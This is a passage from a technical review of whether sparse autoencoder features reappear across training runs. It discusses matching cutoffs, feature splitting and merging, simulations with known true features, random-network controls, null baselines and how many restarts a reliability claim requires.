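Paulo and Belrose found features that had a clear meaning but no match in another run. They scored each feature's explanation by having a language model use it to judge which of 200 passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5, and the average score was 0.72. One feature responded to definite articles and other words common in legal and formal language, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its closest available partner in the other run had an alignment of 0.27 and an explanation about punctuation and short connecting words, which scored 0.46. Another feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations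 of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, and its alignment was 0.10.

These examples show that such features exist but not that they are common, because Paulo and Belrose selected them for a high score in one run and a low score in the other. On average, features that appeared in more runs had better explanations. A good explanation is also only weak evidence that a feature matters to the model, because Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high scores even from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 that had random weights and so had learned nothing about language.

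The other run may also represent legal language without having a single feature for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called stitching, which can distinguish this case from one where the information is missing. Stitching adds a feature from one SAE to another and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the second SAE lacked. If it rises, the second SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

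"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes stitching, which inserts features from one SAE into another, using GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. Adding those 657 features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Stitching unmatched features between two SAEs of the same size trained from different seeds would show how much of their disagreement comes from features that one of them missed. That amount might be small for these SAEs, since 94% of features matched between SAEs of equal size.

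Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect missed discoveries. They assume that activations are sums of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, which may be much longer than the SAE's dictionary. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. Under further conditions on the data, the sparsity and the loss, they prove that an SAE with m entries recovers every feature with

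pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant. Every good SAE therefore finds the most common features. The theorem guarantees nothing about the rarer ones, so runs can differ in which of them they learn.

To test the theory, they trained SAEs of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 entries had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072 entries. Common features were the most likely to persist in the larger SAEs. The theory could also explain why Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries, if the extra entries go to rare features that differ from run to run.

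A fixed list of features may not be the whole explanation. If every unmatched feature came from such a list, each should turn up again after enough runs. But in the nine SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared, the share of features without any match seemed to level off above zero.

### Features that split and merge

Two runs can also differ because features change as a dictionary grows. In an example that Leask and colleagues take from earlier work, a small SAE has one feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE splits that feature into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

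Features can also merge. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two of them. With nine features, an SAE can have one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. Because training rewards sparse codes, a larger SAE may learn a single "blue square" feature even though it adds no information to "blue" and "square".

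Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first one, which had 49,152 features. The second SAE split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with "E". Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so they don't fully describe many of the features.

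Merging could make runs of the same size disagree. If the SAE in the colour example has eight entries, it can hold all six basic features and two of the nine combinations. There are 36 ways to choose those two. If the choice depends on the random seed, the basic features appear in every run, but each combination appears in 22% of them.

A cutoff of 0.7 could miss this disagreement. If "blue" and "square" are equally strong and at right angles, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and nearest-neighbour matching would count it as found in a run that has only "blue". One-to-one matching would normally leave it unmatched, because "blue" is already matched to another feature. In GPT-2, the two methods gave almost the same set of matched features, so such cases are probably rare there.

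There is little direct evidence that splitting explains disagreement between seeds, and Li found some evidence against it. If a feature in one SAE has split into several in another, removing all the parts should have the same effect as removing the original. To test this, Li fitted a weighted sum of all of the other SAE's features to each feature and removed that sum instead. The three settings had 2,048, 1,222 and 544 pairs in which at least one of the two cosines was 0.7 or lower, and at most 11 of these pairs passed the test in any setting. This is evidence against simple splitting in these vision SAEs, but it can't rule out merging, because no weighted sum of "blue" and "square" is active only on blue squares.

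Paulo and Belrose also doubt that a related problem called absorption is the main cause of the disagreement. In absorption, a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one fires, so a feature for words that start with "L" might be silent on "lion". Earlier work found that absorption gets worse with longer training, but Paulo and Belrose's runs agreed more as training went on.

Splitting may also be partly reversible. Peng and colleagues found that a feature for the prefix "a" became harder to recover as the dictionary grew, then easier again in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per input as the largest, so a tight limit on active features may cause much of the splitting. However, TopK runs agree less when more features are active.

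### Different vectors in the same subspace

Even if single features don't return, the region of activation space they cover might. Gerasimov and colleagues first asked how many dimensions a group of decoder vectors really uses. They put the vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values σₖ, which measure how much the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If pₖ is σₖ divided by the sum of all singular values, then

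effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Vectors that extend equally along r directions have an effective rank of r. If two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 1.4, because the second direction contributes little.

In GPT-2, unstable features are confined to fewer dimensions than stable ones. The model's activations have 768 dimensions. In groups of equal size, unstable features had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 (0.59 to 0.65 times 768), depending on the cutoff for "unstable", compared with roughly 620 (0.80 to 0.81 times 768) for stable features.

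The main directions of one run's unstable features described a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run also did almost as well on another. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 0.7. Calling every feature unstable would score about 0.18 if 10% of them are.

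Pure noise vectors, with no preferred directions, would not produce this pattern. But the pattern doesn't prove that the runs represent the same concepts, because poorly trained features could move towards the same part of activation space in every run without representing anything in common.

The shared region is also very large. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, 65% of a vector's squared length. Two runs can share such a region while having almost no features in common within it. If one run placed 1,600 vectors (about the number of unstable features in this SAE) in random directions in 500 dimensions, the best match for a random vector from another run would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

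Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary violates the spark condition, and the uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries doesn't apply.

SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly. The features learned for the other 20 had an average reappearance rate of only about 0.25, but the space they spanned was clearly more similar across runs than expected by chance. Clustering the SAE's reconstruction errors on inputs with one active unstable feature partly recovered the 20 true vectors, although this required knowing how many there were.

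They attribute the low rate to runs that choose different axes within the same plane. That can't be the full explanation if they used their usual cutoff of 0.7. With 20 vectors spread around a plane, almost any direction in it lies within 46 degrees of one of them, so nearly every feature would have a match. Many of the learned vectors must therefore point well outside the plane, perhaps because they include parts of other features.

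This objection no longer holds in higher dimensions, because even thousands of vectors leave most directions without a close neighbour. The choice of axes can easily produce mismatches there, and it may do so in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they have not proved this explanation for every unstable feature. Lim and colleagues' work on crowding, which predicts a feature's stability from its neighbours, fits poorly with a simple version of it.

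### Concepts that occupy a curved region

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts whose values vary continuously and found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges them along curved shapes. The days of the week form a circle, years form a helix and colours form a bowl-like surface. These shapes affect what the model does, since its predictions changed gradually when the researchers moved an activation gradually from one value to the next.

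Ideally, an SAE represents such a shape with a small fixed group of features that spans the space containing it, and every point uses the same group. The paper calls this capture. Alternatively, different features can each cover a small stretch of the shape, like tiles. Real SAEs fell in between, using more features than the shape needed, with partly overlapping ranges. The paper calls this dilution. For example, in representing calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

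Bhalla and colleagues argue that runs disagree because many tilings of one shape are equally good. They did not test this by changing only the seed, but they compared SAEs of different types and found that the decoder vectors aligned only weakly, while activation patterns along a given shape aligned strongly. This is the best evidence that SAEs can share a structure without sharing features, though it covers only shapes the researchers already knew to look for.

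The geometry of a plane limits this explanation too. If two runs each cover a circle around the origin with four or more evenly spaced features, every feature is within 45 degrees of its nearest counterpart, so all of them match at a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7. Tiling can cause mismatches only if there are very few features, the shape needs more than two dimensions, or the runs divide it differently, such as one by decade and the other by last digit.

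SAEs may not always tile a shape. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the origin. The SAEs did not tile these shapes, and adding features soon stopped reducing the error. The paper leaves open whether the shapes in real models are like this.

*PhysSAE* found that the concentration of causal effects in a few features stayed stable even though the features varied between SAE seeds. But it compared this concentration across physics networks trained with different seeds, so the result doesn't show that two SAEs trained on one network capture the same structure.

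### What this implies for whether SAEs apply

If the unmatched features are noise, an SAE can still apply to the part of the activations that the matched features describe, and an analyst loses nothing by dropping the unmatched ones. The small effect of the unmatched features in GPT-2 fits this account best, but they also occupy a shared region and contribute to reconstruction, which suggests that the account is too simple.

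If the disagreeing features are real features that other runs missed, the disagreement does not show that the method is inapplicable. There is a definite set of features, but the dictionary is too small or the search too poor to find all of it in one run. Combining several runs would then be better than dropping the features that do not recur, which would remove real findings, especially about rare concepts.

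If the runs describe one structure in different ways, whether the SAE applies depends on the claim. It does not apply to the claim that a particular feature is a basic unit of the model, because a different set of features would describe the structure equally well. It may still apply to a claim about the whole group of features. A researcher could correctly report that Llama represents the days of the week in a circle even if the first run had a feature for Tuesday and the second did not.

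The evidence supports a much weaker claim about GPT-2's unstable features. Only the region they lie in recurs across restarts, and that region takes up more than half of the activation space, so we learn very little about what the model represents from knowing that a feature lies there.

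## Tests of the check where the right answer is known

Researchers can use simulations to measure how often runs disagree when the method applies, and how often they agree when it doesn't. They choose the true features in a simulation, so they can compare each run with those features as well as with the other runs. Experiments on GPT-2 can't provide these error rates because nobody knows GPT-2's true features.

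### When agreement follows the truth

Song and colleagues ran a small simulation with 16 true features in eight dimensions and gave each SAE exactly 16 dictionary entries. They used five seeds and computed the same average cosine similarity against the true features (recovery) and between runs (agreement). TopK SAEs reached a recovery of 0.97, while standard ReLU SAEs reached only 0.63. For both types, agreement tracked recovery during training and ended close to it.

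The ReLU SAEs' recovery of 0.63 was little better than chance. Random directions in eight dimensions are often similar, and a rough calculation gives two unrelated random dictionaries of this size a score of about 0.6 after one-to-one matching. The ReLU SAEs' low agreement was therefore a correct warning about them, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the data lacked a definite sparse structure, because the TopK SAEs found one.

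Agreement between runs can stand in for recovery because each run makes its own errors. If a feature has a cosine of r with the truth in both runs, and the two errors are unrelated, the cosine between the runs is about r², or 0.81 when r = 0.9. Agreement is then lower than recovery, which fits Song and colleagues' observation that it was a practical lower bound. The bound fails when runs share their errors, as the topic models in "Repeatability is not recovery" did, because two runs with the same error agree perfectly however large the error is. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that the runs could have made different errors.

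Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether agreement between runs predicts how well individual features are recovered. They simulated data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions and trained two TopK SAEs on it, each with 512 entries. How closely a learned feature matched one in the other SAE correlated with how closely it matched a true feature (r = 0.625), so agreement accounted for about 39% of the variation in recovery.

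The main exceptions were about 15 features in each SAE, or 3% of the dictionary, that agreed well across runs but resembled no true feature. With luckier starting weights, there were only about five. These features fired much less often than the others, so an analyst could catch most of them by checking firing rates. Marks and colleagues don't explain why such features agree. They may all point away from the average data point, which would keep them from firing and make them similar in every run. If so, they should also be nearly identical to one another within a single SAE.

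### Spare entries, missing entries and the wrong sparsity

Song and colleagues' oversized dictionary gave a false alarm, with agreement of only 0.77 although recovery was 0.95. This happened because the SAEs learned many features more than once, which filled the spare entries with duplicates. There were only 80 true features, but when Song and colleagues ranked the 160 learned features by similarity to the truth, the similarity stayed high well past rank 80.

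Duplicates can lower the score even when both runs find every true feature. Suppose there are two true features, F and G, and each SAE has three entries. One run learns F twice and G once, and the other learns F once and G twice. One-to-one matching pairs F with F and G with G, then pairs the spare F with the spare G. If F and G are at right angles, the agreement is 0.67, whereas nearest-neighbour matching would give 1.

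The figures are consistent with this. If the best 80 entries had unrelated errors, they would agree at about 0.95², or 0.90. The other 80 would then have to average 0.64 for the overall score to be 0.77. An analyst who looked at the distribution of matches instead of the average might therefore see a reliable half and a doubtful half.

Duplicates probably aren't the main reason SAEs trained on language models disagree. If they were, switching from one-to-one to nearest-neighbour matching would remove much of the disagreement, but Paulo and Belrose found it made almost no difference on Pythia.

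With 80 entries for 800 true features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement 0.60. The low agreement is a correct warning here, and the result is worse than the recovery score suggests because much of both scores is chance. A near-identical simulation, which the paper says had 20 dimensions, gave a recovery of 0.742 and an agreement of 0.621. In 20 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 others, and two random dictionaries with 80 entries agree at about 0.5. Chance raises recovery more than agreement because each entry has 800 candidates to match instead of 80.

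The same simulation shows that agreement can rise without any gain in recovery. Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into groups and drew each data point's eight active features from one group. As the number of groups went from 1 to 100, agreement rose from 0.621 to 0.665, while recovery stayed between 0.740 and 0.747. With 100 groups, where agreement was highest, each group has only eight features, so all eight are always active together. If their strengths are Gaussian, as in the matched simulation, no method can identify the individual features, for the same reason that ICA can't separate Gaussian sources.

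In both simulations the SAE used the correct number of active features, which an analyst normally doesn't know. Song and colleagues varied this number, k, in a further experiment where the true value was eight. Recovery peaked at k = 8, fell sharply at lower values and declined more gently at higher ones, so they advise erring slightly on the high side. They also suggest that low agreement with acceptable reconstruction may mean k is too high, and that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean it is too low. In the second case, agreement would be falsely reassuring because every run would merge the same features. This second warning sign remains a conjecture, because they report recovery but not agreement for this experiment, and they state elsewhere in the paper that too small a k also lowers agreement.

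### A network that has learned nothing

A simulation shows whether runs agree when there is something to find, but not whether they disagree when there is nothing. To test that, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and the SAE settings the same. A large share of features were stable for the trained GPT-2, but that share collapsed for the random one, where most features were unstable across a wide range of cosine cutoffs. The runs could have agreed even with nothing to find, since k-means can return stable clusters from data without any groups.

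The usual quality scores do not reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' automatic explanations could also score highly on the random network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across many sizes of Pythia and several ways of randomizing the weights, explanation scores and reconstruction were in many settings similar to those from trained models. This is probably because activations in a random network still depend on the input text, so a feature can respond to one particular word and be easy to explain without reflecting anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from randomized networks and measuring how abstract features are.

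On this evidence, comparing restarts reveals something that explanation scores do not, but it is less clear what. Training changes the general shape of the activations as well as their content, for instance by stretching them along a few directions, and shape alone might make dictionaries easier to match. A stricter control would use artificial activations with the same correlations as the trained network's but no other structure. If SAEs agreed on those too, the stable share in GPT-2 would be weaker evidence of learned features than it seems.

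### Agreement that comes from the set-up

Agreement between runs means little if they had no chance to differ. For example, a deterministic method, such as factorization from a fixed start, gives the same result on every run, for any dataset.

A shared seed has a similar but less obvious effect. If every SAE in a collection starts from the same weights, as in Gemma Scope, entry number 500 starts in the same direction in all of them. Anyone can check for this effect by downloading two such SAEs and matching their features. Entry numbers are otherwise arbitrary, so a random one-to-one pairing of two dictionaries would match only one entry, on average, to the entry with the same number. If thousands of features match the entry with the same number in the other SAE, the shared start is responsible for at least part of the agreement.

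Most of the SAE experiments described so far also fix the order of the training data, which, as Lim and colleagues noted, probably makes runs easier to match. But small changes to the data may not matter much, at least in vision models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found about as much disagreement when they altered 5% or 10% of the data as when they changed only the seed.

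### Methods designed to raise agreement

**Archetypal SAEs.** Fel and colleagues restrict where an SAE's decoder vectors can point. They first summarize a vision model's activations as 32,000 k-means centres, which stay fixed. Each decoder vector must then be a weighted average of these centres, plus a small correction in the "relaxed" version. An ordinary SAE's decoder vectors can point in any direction, including ones that don't occur in the data.

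The paper compares this with other methods on the model DINOv2. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of non-negative matrix factorization that accept negative data. For the last column, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, trained a small dictionary with one entry per type of object, and checked how well the best single entry predicted whether an object was present.

| Method | Agreement | Variance explained | Accuracy on known objects |
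|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 90% | 81% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.71 | 84% | 80% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67% | 83% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% | 76% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89% | 94% |

The archetypal SAE's agreement is almost 0.4 higher than TopK's, and its reconstruction is hardly worse. It is also much better at finding the known objects, which is independent evidence that its dictionary is better. (Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with nine types of object and 80% with twenty, so 81% is a weak result.) Convex NMF is just as consistent as the archetypal SAE but does worse than TopK on the objects, so high agreement doesn't predict accuracy across methods.

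Another test measured how well dictionaries align with an image classifier's class directions. With 32,000 entries, alignment rose from 0.17 to 0.56 on one network and from 0.29 to 0.50 on another. This test may favour archetypal SAEs, because averages of activations are likely to lie near the class averages, and a trained classifier's directions also tend to point towards the class averages.

The agreement of 0.93 is hard to interpret. In the published pseudocode, the decoder's entries start at the centres, in order, with no randomness. If all four runs used the same centres, their decoders started out identical, much as they would with a shared seed. A single direction also accounts for about 17% of the vectors' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK, so even unrelated archetypal vectors will tend to be somewhat similar. The method may not carry over to text, since Gerasimov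 and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on language model activations.

**Mutual feature regularization.** Marks and colleagues train several SAEs side by side and add a penalty when their features differ. They also restart any SAE that has too many inactive features early on. They reason that every run tends to find the true features, while errors differ between runs, so penalizing differences should favour true features. In their simulation, the SAEs recovered more of the known features, and the group of false features that agreed across runs disappeared. Restarting alone may account for much of the improvement, since adding the penalty changed the final reconstruction error by only 2.4%.

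On GPT-2, the penalty reduced reconstruction error at the three sparsest settings, by up to 17.5% of the baseline's error, and raised it at the other two. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were better with the penalty than without it at all five settings. But the prediction loss was still between 9.4 and 10.1, against 3.12 for the unmodified model. The SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens and were poor with or without the penalty.

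Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on weight size to TopK SAEs. The penalty killed about 90% of the dictionary but greatly raised the share of surviving features that recurred across restarts. As independent evidence, they tested steering by adding a feature's decoder vector to the activations during text generation and having a language model judge whether the text moved towards the feature's meaning. Steering succeeded in 6.3% of trials without the penalty and 13.0% with it.

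Those figures cover only features for which the automatic pipeline produced a valid explanation. Without the penalty, all 300 sampled features had one, but with it only 185 did. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 72 out of 900, or 8.0%, and the difference from the rate without the penalty could easily be chance. The average explanation score did not change. So the penalty makes features much more reproducible, but there is only weak evidence that it makes them better.

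**Ordered features.** *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) introduces SAEs whose features have a strict order. During training, the method cuts off the list of features at a random point, and the features before the cut have to reconstruct the activation alone. The most useful features therefore move to the front. The paper proves that this recovers ordered features in a special case and reports better agreement on Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-70M.

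Agreement scores already ignore the order of entries, so fixing the order can't raise them directly, but it can break ties. Principal component analysis breaks them by picking the direction with the most variance, then the next, and so on. It returns the same directions every time unless two variances are equal, but those directions are usually not the sources that ICA looks for. A tie-breaking rule gives every analyst the same answer, even though that answer fits the data no better than the alternatives.

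Looser forms of ordering have had different effects. Matryoshka SAEs, which the ordered SAEs extend, train a small dictionary inside a larger one. Song and colleagues found that they agreed less across restarts than TopK SAEs did on Pythia-160M (0.63 against 0.82). Gerasimov and colleagues tried a variant in which one dictionary has to work at several levels of sparsity. Its stable share on GPT-2 was 72%, compared with 52% for TopK, but it explained slightly less variance.

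Gerasimov and colleagues took the 16,384 features that recurred most often across many runs, used them as the starting dictionary for a new SAE, and trained it briefly. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained almost as much variance. The score on a test of whether single features identify known concepts rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and the average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850. Scores on two tests of removing one concept without disturbing others fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090. Selecting for recurrence therefore did little harm, but it didn't clearly produce a more accurate dictionary.

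### Once training rewards agreement

If an SAE's decoder were frozen at a published list of vectors, its restarts would agree perfectly on any data, including noise. This is the extreme case of what these methods do, and it suggests that agreement between restarts isn't evidence that a method applies when the method was designed to produce that agreement.

Decomposition methods can legitimately rely on assumptions to produce agreement between restarts, and a new method can add one. ICA assumes independent sources, SAEs assume sparsity, and the uniqueness theorems hold only under such assumptions. ICA runs can still scatter on Gaussian data, and the analyst can see from the scatter that the method's assumptions don't hold. Agreement remains informative for a new method if its runs also disagree when the structure it assumes is missing.

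Researchers can test this by applying the random-network control to the new method as well. If archetypal SAEs agreed at 0.93 on a DINOv2 with random weights, the same score on the trained model would not be evidence of what DINOv2 has learned. Agreement of 0.6 on the random network would remove most of the objection.

Methods that share information between runs need a different safeguard. When SAEs are trained together under a penalty for disagreement, their agreement shows little more than that the penalty worked. One could instead train two such groups independently, from different seeds, and compare an SAE from one group with an SAE from the other. For features pooled across runs, one can select features using half of the runs and measure how often they recur in the other half. Using the same runs for both steps will make some features look reproducible by chance.

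Even with these safeguards, researchers need evidence from something the training didn't target, such as known objects or a feature's effect on the model's output. This evidence is strongest for archetypal SAEs, though only for vision models. For mutual regularization, it is good only in simulation.

Disagreement between restarts is more informative when the method is designed to reduce it. For example, the SAE started from pooled features that recur across restarts, yet some of them drifted towards less reproducible directions. A poor random start could not have caused this drift.

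## Setting a threshold and choosing the number of restarts

Most SAE studies count two features as matched if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, a value taken from earlier work. A check that accepts or rejects a decomposition also needs cutoffs for how often a feature must be matched across restarts and what share of features must be matched that often. A strict similarity cutoff can't make up for too few restarts, and neither the similarity cutoff nor the number of restarts determines how many failures an analyst should tolerate. Clustering, ICA and mutational signature analyses also use cutoffs, but for different scores, so their values don't apply here.

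### How similar unrelated features can be

Take a random unit vector in d dimensions and a fixed unit vector. Their cosine averages 0. Its variance is 1/d, because the squared cosines with d perpendicular directions must add up to 1. For large d the cosine is close to Gaussian, so it exceeds a value t with a probability of roughly exp(−dt²/2). If there are N fixed vectors, the expected number above t is roughly N exp(−dt²/2), which falls to one when

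t = √(2 ln N / d).

This is roughly the largest cosine that chance produces, and it comes to 0.19 for the Pythia-70M SAEs of Lim and colleagues (N = 8,192 and d = 512) and 0.08 for the Llama SAEs of Paulo and Belrose (N = 131,072 and d = 4,096). Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, gives the sharper value √(1 − N^(−2/(d−1))), which is nearly the same when ln N is small compared with d. Zhang also proves that for large N and d the largest cosine almost never exceeds this sharper value, however the N vectors are arranged, as long as the vector they are compared with is random.

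A cosine cutoff of 0.7 is far stricter than needed to rule out chance matches. In 512 dimensions, it would take more than 10⁷⁰ random vectors before one was likely to match a given vector that well. But two features that pass the cutoff can still differ in most of what they add to a reconstruction, because at a cosine of 0.7 only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

The margin also disappears in small simulations. With 16 dictionary entries in eight dimensions, a random vector has a match above 0.7 about a quarter of the time, or 44% of the time if the analyst ignores the sign. The same can happen in a wide model if its features occupy only a few dimensions. If 8,192 features all lay in the same 20 dimensions, a random vector in those dimensions would have a match above 0.7 about 80% of the time. GPT-2's unstable features avoid this problem because they spread over at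 least about 450 dimensions.

A shared offset also raises the chance level. Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.36 between k-means centres before they subtracted the mean activation. An offset of that size would raise the largest chance cosine in the Pythia-70M example from 0.19 to about 0.48.

### Agreement measured against chance

A null baseline matters more for an average cosine than for a count of matches above 0.7, because the average includes every feature's best match, even if that match is accidental. Liu derives the expected average for random dictionaries, and the predictions were within 0.03% of simulated values for widths from 128 to 1,024. An analyst can therefore calculate this baseline without simulation.

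Agreement between restarts can develop late in training. When Liu's SAEs for modular arithmetic had stopped improving their reconstruction, their agreement was still at the chance level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar pattern for SAEs trained with limited compute on stored activations. Reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the null. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement between activations and between the features' effects lagged behind. So even when decoders agree, it may be too early to make a claim about when features fire.

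Liu reports scores as multiples of the chance level, which are hard to compare across models. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, sufficiently trained SAEs scored 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level, whether the dictionary was 1.3 or 10 times as large as the effective rank of the activations. The SAEs for modular arithmetic scored only 2.44 times the chance level, but their network has 128 dimensions and a chance level of about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance. The adjusted Rand index uses a better scale, (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical dictionaries. On that scale, the modular arithmetic score of 0.73 becomes about 0.61.

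An agreement score can be far above chance and still be misleading. Some training recipes reset features that have stopped firing. In Liu's experiment, resetting them raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, about three times the chance level and well above the 0.73 that ordinary training approaches after more than 1,000 epochs. The score then fell below that of the baseline SAEs. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics rather than learned structure. Perhaps the reset gives the dead features similar new directions in every run. The problem was found by measuring agreement again at a later checkpoint, and could not have been found by comparing the score with that of random dictionaries.

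### What each null baseline rules out

Random dictionaries are the easiest baseline to beat. Researchers have used several others, which keep more of the real situation.

| Null baseline | What it keeps | What a higher real score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionaries | The number of features and dimensions | The matches are not luck from many comparisons |
| Rotated dictionary | Also the angles between features of the same dictionary | The result does not come from how crowded the dictionaries are |
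| SAEs trained on a network with random weights | The architecture, the text and the SAE recipe | Agreement depends on something that training gave the network |
| SAE retrained on an unchanged network | The network and the recipe | Features moved more than retraining alone moves them |

Lim and colleagues used the rotated baseline, applying a random rotation to one of two dictionaries. This preserves the angles between its vectors but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no feature had a match above 0.7. This follows from Zhang's theorem, because a random rotation makes each vector random relative to the other dictionary, however that dictionary is arranged. For single matches, the rotated baseline is therefore no stricter than a baseline of random vectors. It is useful for testing whether some property of a dictionary's geometry could produce a result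 by itself.

Both dictionaries favour certain directions because they are learned from the same activations. Neither baseline preserves these directions, and neither does a network with random weights, because its activations are distributed differently. Preserving them would require drawing random vectors with the same mean and correlations as the real features.

The last baseline in the table is for researchers who track features during fine-tuning. They often retrain the SAE at every checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE, and interpret any movement of the features as a change in the model. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* instead retrains the SAE with the same recipe on an unchanged model, so any drift must come from the retraining.

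A null distribution can also set the similarity cutoff. For each number of active features k, Lim and colleagues took the best similarity between a feature and several random others, and used the 95th percentile of these values as the cutoff. By design, about 5% of unrelated features would pass. This matters little when most features pass, as they did at k = 64 and k = 128. At k = 256, only 13% to 15% passed, so chance could account for about a third of the matches. The cutoff may also be too low, because a real match is the best of 8,192 candidates, while the null uses the best of only several. For both reasons, the collapse at k = 256 looks worse than it does in the calibrated figures.

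### How many restarts a claim needs

The number of restarts limits what an analyst can conclude about the second cutoff, which is how often a feature must reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues treat the number of matches as binomial. They assume that, for a given feature in the anchor run, every other run contains a match with the same probability p, independently of the others. If all n comparisons produce a match, the lower 95% confidence limit for p is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so pⁿ = 0.05 and p = 0.05^(1/n).

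| Comparisons, all with a match | Reappearance rate exceeds (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

Lim and colleagues call a feature stable if it matches in both of two other runs, which shows only that its match rate is above 0.22. Showing that the rate is above 0.95 takes 59 matches in 59 comparisons, which requires 60 trained SAEs. If one comparison fails, it takes 93 comparisons in total. Gerasimov and colleagues make 95 comparisons, which still leaves some doubt about borderline cases. A feature with 91 matches meets their definition of stable, since 91/95 is above 0.95, but the lower limit for its true match rate is about 0.91.

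The limits assume no prior knowledge, but some is available for SAEs. In GPT-2, about 52% of features have a rate of at least 0.95 and about 10% have a rate of at most 0.05. If the rest are spread evenly between those values, a rough calculation suggests that about four fifths of the features that match in two out of two comparisons have a rate of at least 0.95. Two restarts are therefore more useful than the table implies, at least for SAEs like these. But about one in five features labelled "stable" would still have a rate below 0.95, and an analyst can't tell which ones.

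A claim about the dictionary as a whole needs far fewer runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares two. Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that predict a block's output from its input, and the study counts a feature as shared if the other run has a feature whose encoder and decoder cosine similarities with it are both above 0.7. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 3 4B, about 22,000 were shared. This is decent evidence that very few features recur, because the count averages over a million cases, but it is weak evidence about any one of the 22,000, since a single match shows only that a feature's recurrence rate is above 0.05. In most configurations, more than half of the shared features were close copies of single neurons in the original network, which every run can find because those neurons are already part of the network.

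Comparing every pair of runs increases the number of comparisons but not the number of independent runs. Five SAEs give ten pairs, and one badly trained SAE lowers the score of four of them. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore treats pairs as dependent when it calculates uncertainty. A simple way to account for this dependence is to leave out one run at a time and measure how much the average score changes.

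### Limiting the number of false selections

An analyst who screens thousands of features will accept some by chance. If 10,000 features each had a reappearance rate of 0.22, about 500 would match in both of two comparisons. A statistical theorem bounds the number of such errors in a related problem.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, consider methods that pick relevant variables from a long list, such as the genes that help predict a disease. They run the method on many random halves of the data and keep the variables that it selects in at least a share π of the runs. If there are p variables, and a run selects q of them on average, the expected number V of irrelevant variables they keep satisfies

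E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

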